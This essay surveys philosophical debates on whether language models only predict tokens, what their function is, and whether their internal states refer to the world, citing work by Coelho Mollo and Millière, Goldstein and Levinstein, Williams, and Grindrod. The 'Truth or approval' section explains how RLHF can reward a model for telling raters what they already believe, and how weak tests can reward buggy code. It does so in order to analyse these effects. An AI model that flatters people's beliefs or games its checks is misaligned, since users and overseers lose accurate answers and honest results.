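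On one view, language models are like Play-Doh, because developers fine-tune them to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports. "Yes" would then be a failure for an assistant optimised to answer questions, even though it was a good prediction for the base model. How we describe a model's function also affects what we can reasonably demand of it. It is hard to blame a mere text predictor for biased output, but we hold a source of advice to a higher standard.

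The argument may not reduce base models to predictors, because their design history includes more than their training loss. Developers also choose a model's data and architecture partly by how well earlier models did on tests of arithmetic, translation and so on. If choosing moulds and colours helped to make Play-Doh a toy, these choices should also help to determine a base model's function. If only the loss counted, using GPT-3 without further training to answer trivia questions would be a use outside its function, like using WD-40 on a bicycle chain. That would concede a good deal to the sceptic, since pretraining may have produced most of the abilities in dispute.

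It is also unclear how much redesign is enough. LIMA became a fairly good assistant after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with the ordinary next-token loss. The argument still applies despite the unchanged loss, since it depends on why the developers made the adjustment. But the old function may survive alongside the new one. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) observes that next-token generation usually remains prominent after RLHF, and OpenAI deliberately kept some next-token prediction in InstructGPT's final training stage. So the argument better supports the claim that a trained model is not just a predictor than the claim that it is no longer one.

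### The gene's-eye view

Downes, Forber and Grzankowski's second argument is about explanation and also applies to base models. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Both systems predict tokens, so "it predicts tokens" doesn't explain why their abilities differ.

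They compare the sceptic to a biologist who takes the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene*. On this view, natural selection operates only on genes, and organisms are their products. Its critics reply that some patterns make sense only if we consider selection at several levels at once. For example, some stretches of DNA spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand what happens, a biologist has to follow both selection for copying among genes and selection against disruption among genomes.

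The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with the world determine which replicators spread. By analogy, tokens resemble genes, and sentences and paragraphs resemble organisms. A model writes a paragraph one token at a time, but a list of the tokens doesn't explain how a good answer is organised. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski conclude that a language model both predicts the next token and maps the network of relations among tokens.

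A sceptic can accept most of this. Being trained to predict text about baseball explains fairly well why a system knows about pitchers and not eggs. Next-token prediction, as developers define it, always uses the earlier tokens in the context. The three philosophers instead describe prediction from the previous token alone as the simplest case, and treat the use of many earlier tokens as a sign of something more. The relations among tokens are part of how the model predicts, so they count against the claim that it is "just" predicting the next token only if the sceptic meant that nothing interesting goes on inside.

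Their account of learning is less accurate. They describe a learner that picks a response at random and gives it more weight if it succeeds, so that the best responses come to dominate, as successful types do in a population. Pretraining doesn't work this way. As with the children's sums, a learner with a fixed reward for matching the trivia pages would end up saying "Yes" nearly every time, while pretraining pushes the model towards giving "Yes" a probability of 0.6. Their description fits reinforcement learning on checkable answers much better. This affects little of their argument, because the case for explaining paragraphs at their own level is the same however the model learned to write them.

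### Whether the words are about the world

If a model's function is only to predict text, its internal states might represent only text. In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that a prediction task confined to language could make a system's words be about things in the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models learn patterns in what people write about the world, not patterns in the world itself.

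*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) defends the opposite conclusion. It asks whether a model's internal states can refer to things outside language without a human interpreter to supply the meaning, and sets aside whether the model understands anything. According to the theories it draws on, a state refers to a thing only if it has a suitable causal connection to that thing and a suitable history.

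The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium because they learned of it from others whose knowledge traces back to the substance itself. Similarly, almost everyone who knows that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon learned this from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain.

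In discussing a language model's history, they distinguish two functions. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, and text alone determines whether it succeeds. An ultimate function is a broader goal served by those predictions, such as describing the world accurately. A "Yes" about the Great Wall can fulfil the proximate function and fail the ultimate one. The question is whether anything in a model's training gives it an ultimate function that depends on what the world is like.

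They think RLHF can, because developers usually tell raters to prefer truthful answers. The training then rewards the model partly for matching the facts, so a false answer is a failure by the standard set in training. This holds even if the model often fails. Prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm states still represent predators.

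More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind. For example, a prompt might pair several colour words with the numbers computers use for those colours, then give a new colour word. The model's answer is then correct if it matches the colour that word names.

Their account also implies that adding pictures to a model's training isn't enough for it to refer to things in the world. They argue that CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, fails to refer because nothing in its training gives it a function beyond matching. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a network trained to predict game moves might refer to the pieces. If training a network to predict moves can select states that track the board, training it to match captions to photographs should be able to select states that track dogs.

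### What prediction alone selects

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, states the historical condition more precisely, requiring that selection gave the internal states the function of carrying information about the world. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still treat fine-tuning as their most straightforward case. They say, "more tentatively", that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games. They have in mind states like OthelloGPT's record of the board, which training preserved because it improved the predictions.

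Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more confident. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that training is selective enough to count as such a process. If they are right, any optimisation that preserves what works, including pretraining, can supply a goal.

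Training differs from evolution in that mutations are random, while the training algorithm calculates a useful direction for each change. That difference doesn't seem to matter here. The theory requires that a state exists because of what it did, and both processes can meet that requirement.

Goldstein and Levinstein recognise that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. Training first rewards plausible continuations and then rewards telling people, in their words, "what they want to hear". A model might still represent the world because doing so helps it produce such text. For instance, it would predict the trivia pages better if one internal state tracked whether the wall is visible and another tracked whether the writer is careful. It could then predict "No" from an astronomer and "Yes" from a careless quiz site.

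In that case, the part that tracks visibility could have the function of getting a fact right, although the whole system's function is to predict text. The model could write "Yes" on the quiz page without an internal error, because it correctly represents both the fact and the writer's mistake. A description of the whole system's task therefore doesn't determine what its parts represent. This doesn't show that the model has beliefs or desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open. They think the answer depends on whether the model's behaviour is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it.

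It is hard to show that the state tracks the wall and not what people write about it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that in a pretrained model, such states represent only how words occur together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines the same problem for states that mirror the structure of something. For example, researchers have found that prompts with similar colour words, such as "violet" and "purple", tend to produce similar activations, and that the pattern of these similarities roughly matches the similarities between the colours themselves.

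Williams points out that such matches are easy to find, so a match isn't enough for representation. The system must also use the match, and the match must explain why the system succeeds at some task. In rats, certain brain cells respond to particular places, and the connections between the cells mirror the distances between the places. If a rat uses this map to find the shortest route, the map's accuracy explains why the rat reaches its goal. The activations for colour words might match the colours only because both match the way people use colour words. If the pattern of word use explains the model's success more directly, the evidence favours the view that the model represents words rather than colours.

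For this reason, Williams concludes only that language models may represent the world, and that experiments could help decide whether they do. He also thinks a text-only model faces a particular difficulty, because its tasks seem to concern only text.

### Truth or approval

RLHF rewards answers that seem true to raters, whether or not they are true. A rater who believes the myth about the Great Wall will prefer "Yes". Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions and have correct beliefs about 95 of them. A model that always gives the true answer will please them 95 times, while one that always says what they believe will please them 100 times. Both models earn the same reward on the 95 questions the raters are right about, but on the other five, the model that agrees with the raters earns more.

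*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. The paper adds that this does not rule out understanding, because a system can be competent about the world without representing it directly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection is never perfect. Ancestral frogs sometimes snapped at things that weren't food, yet we still say their brain states were about flies. Raters' beliefs are mostly true, often because the raters checked. But if every rater believes a myth, the reward favours it every time, and the training gives the model no reason to treat "Yes" as an error. How far RLHF selects for truth therefore depends on the topic and on whether the raters look things up.

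Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids part of this problem, because a program can compare a sum with the correct total without relying on human judgment. But the training still selects for passing the check, so if a programming task has weak tests, a program with a serious bug may earn the full reward.

### Function from use

Another option is to define a system's function without reference to its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its only training was next-token prediction.

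Nobody designed the network's internal parts, so it is unclear how anyone's intentions could give those parts functions. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know this, but on this view the minerals still had the function of forming those plates, because that is how they contributed to what the builders wanted. Similarly, a part of a network has the function of tracking visibility if doing so helps the chatbot answer questions. If the part fails to track visibility, it malfunctions, regardless of what training selected it for.

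The account gives a different verdict on WD-40, which has the function of lubricating if people use it to lubricate. It also means that a base model can have functions beyond prediction without any fine-tuning. For the Great Wall question, the possible functions give different standards of error:

| What the model is for | Source of the function | Is "Yes" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the trivia pages | Pretraining | No |
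| Pleasing raters | RLHF, if raters go by their own beliefs | Only if the raters know better |
| Giving true answers | RLHF, if raters check the facts | Yes |
| Running a quiz | Use | Yes |
| Showing what people wrongly believe | Use | No |

The paper's main argument for this account is that researchers who look inside a model are typically trying to explain why it succeeds or fails at its current job, and its training history is relevant only as a clue. This is persuasive for engineering but less satisfying as a theory of what the model itself represents, because the same activation could be working correctly for a folklorist and malfunctioning for a quiz company at the same moment. The account therefore doesn't help answer whether the model's states have meaning without a human interpreter.

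### Meaning from a shared language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks this debate has focused on the wrong kind of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories of how mental states get their content. Grindrod doubts that language models have mental content of their own, but argues that their words can be meaningful anyway because they belong to an existing language. He applies two theories of linguistic meaning, one from Gareth Evans's account of names and one from Millikan's work on language. On Evans's account, a model can use a name meaningfully by taking part in an existing practice of using it, although it can't be one of the speakers whose acquaintance with the person or thing named sustains the practice.

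A model trained only to predict missing words may still be sensitive to meaning. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't said anything about Nero, and a sceptic might say the same of the model because it merely learned to predict words. Grindrod replies that the vectors that models learn for words are also useful for many other tasks involving meaning, such as translation and telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. This suggests that a word's pattern of use contains a good deal of information about its meaning. The model may not use that information as a speaker would, but the ant has no such information, since the way people use "Nero" had no effect on its path.

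If Grindrod is right, "Yes" is a false answer to the question about the Great Wall because of what the words mean in English, even if the model that wrote it has no function except prediction. The model's function would still determine whether the model failed by writing something false.
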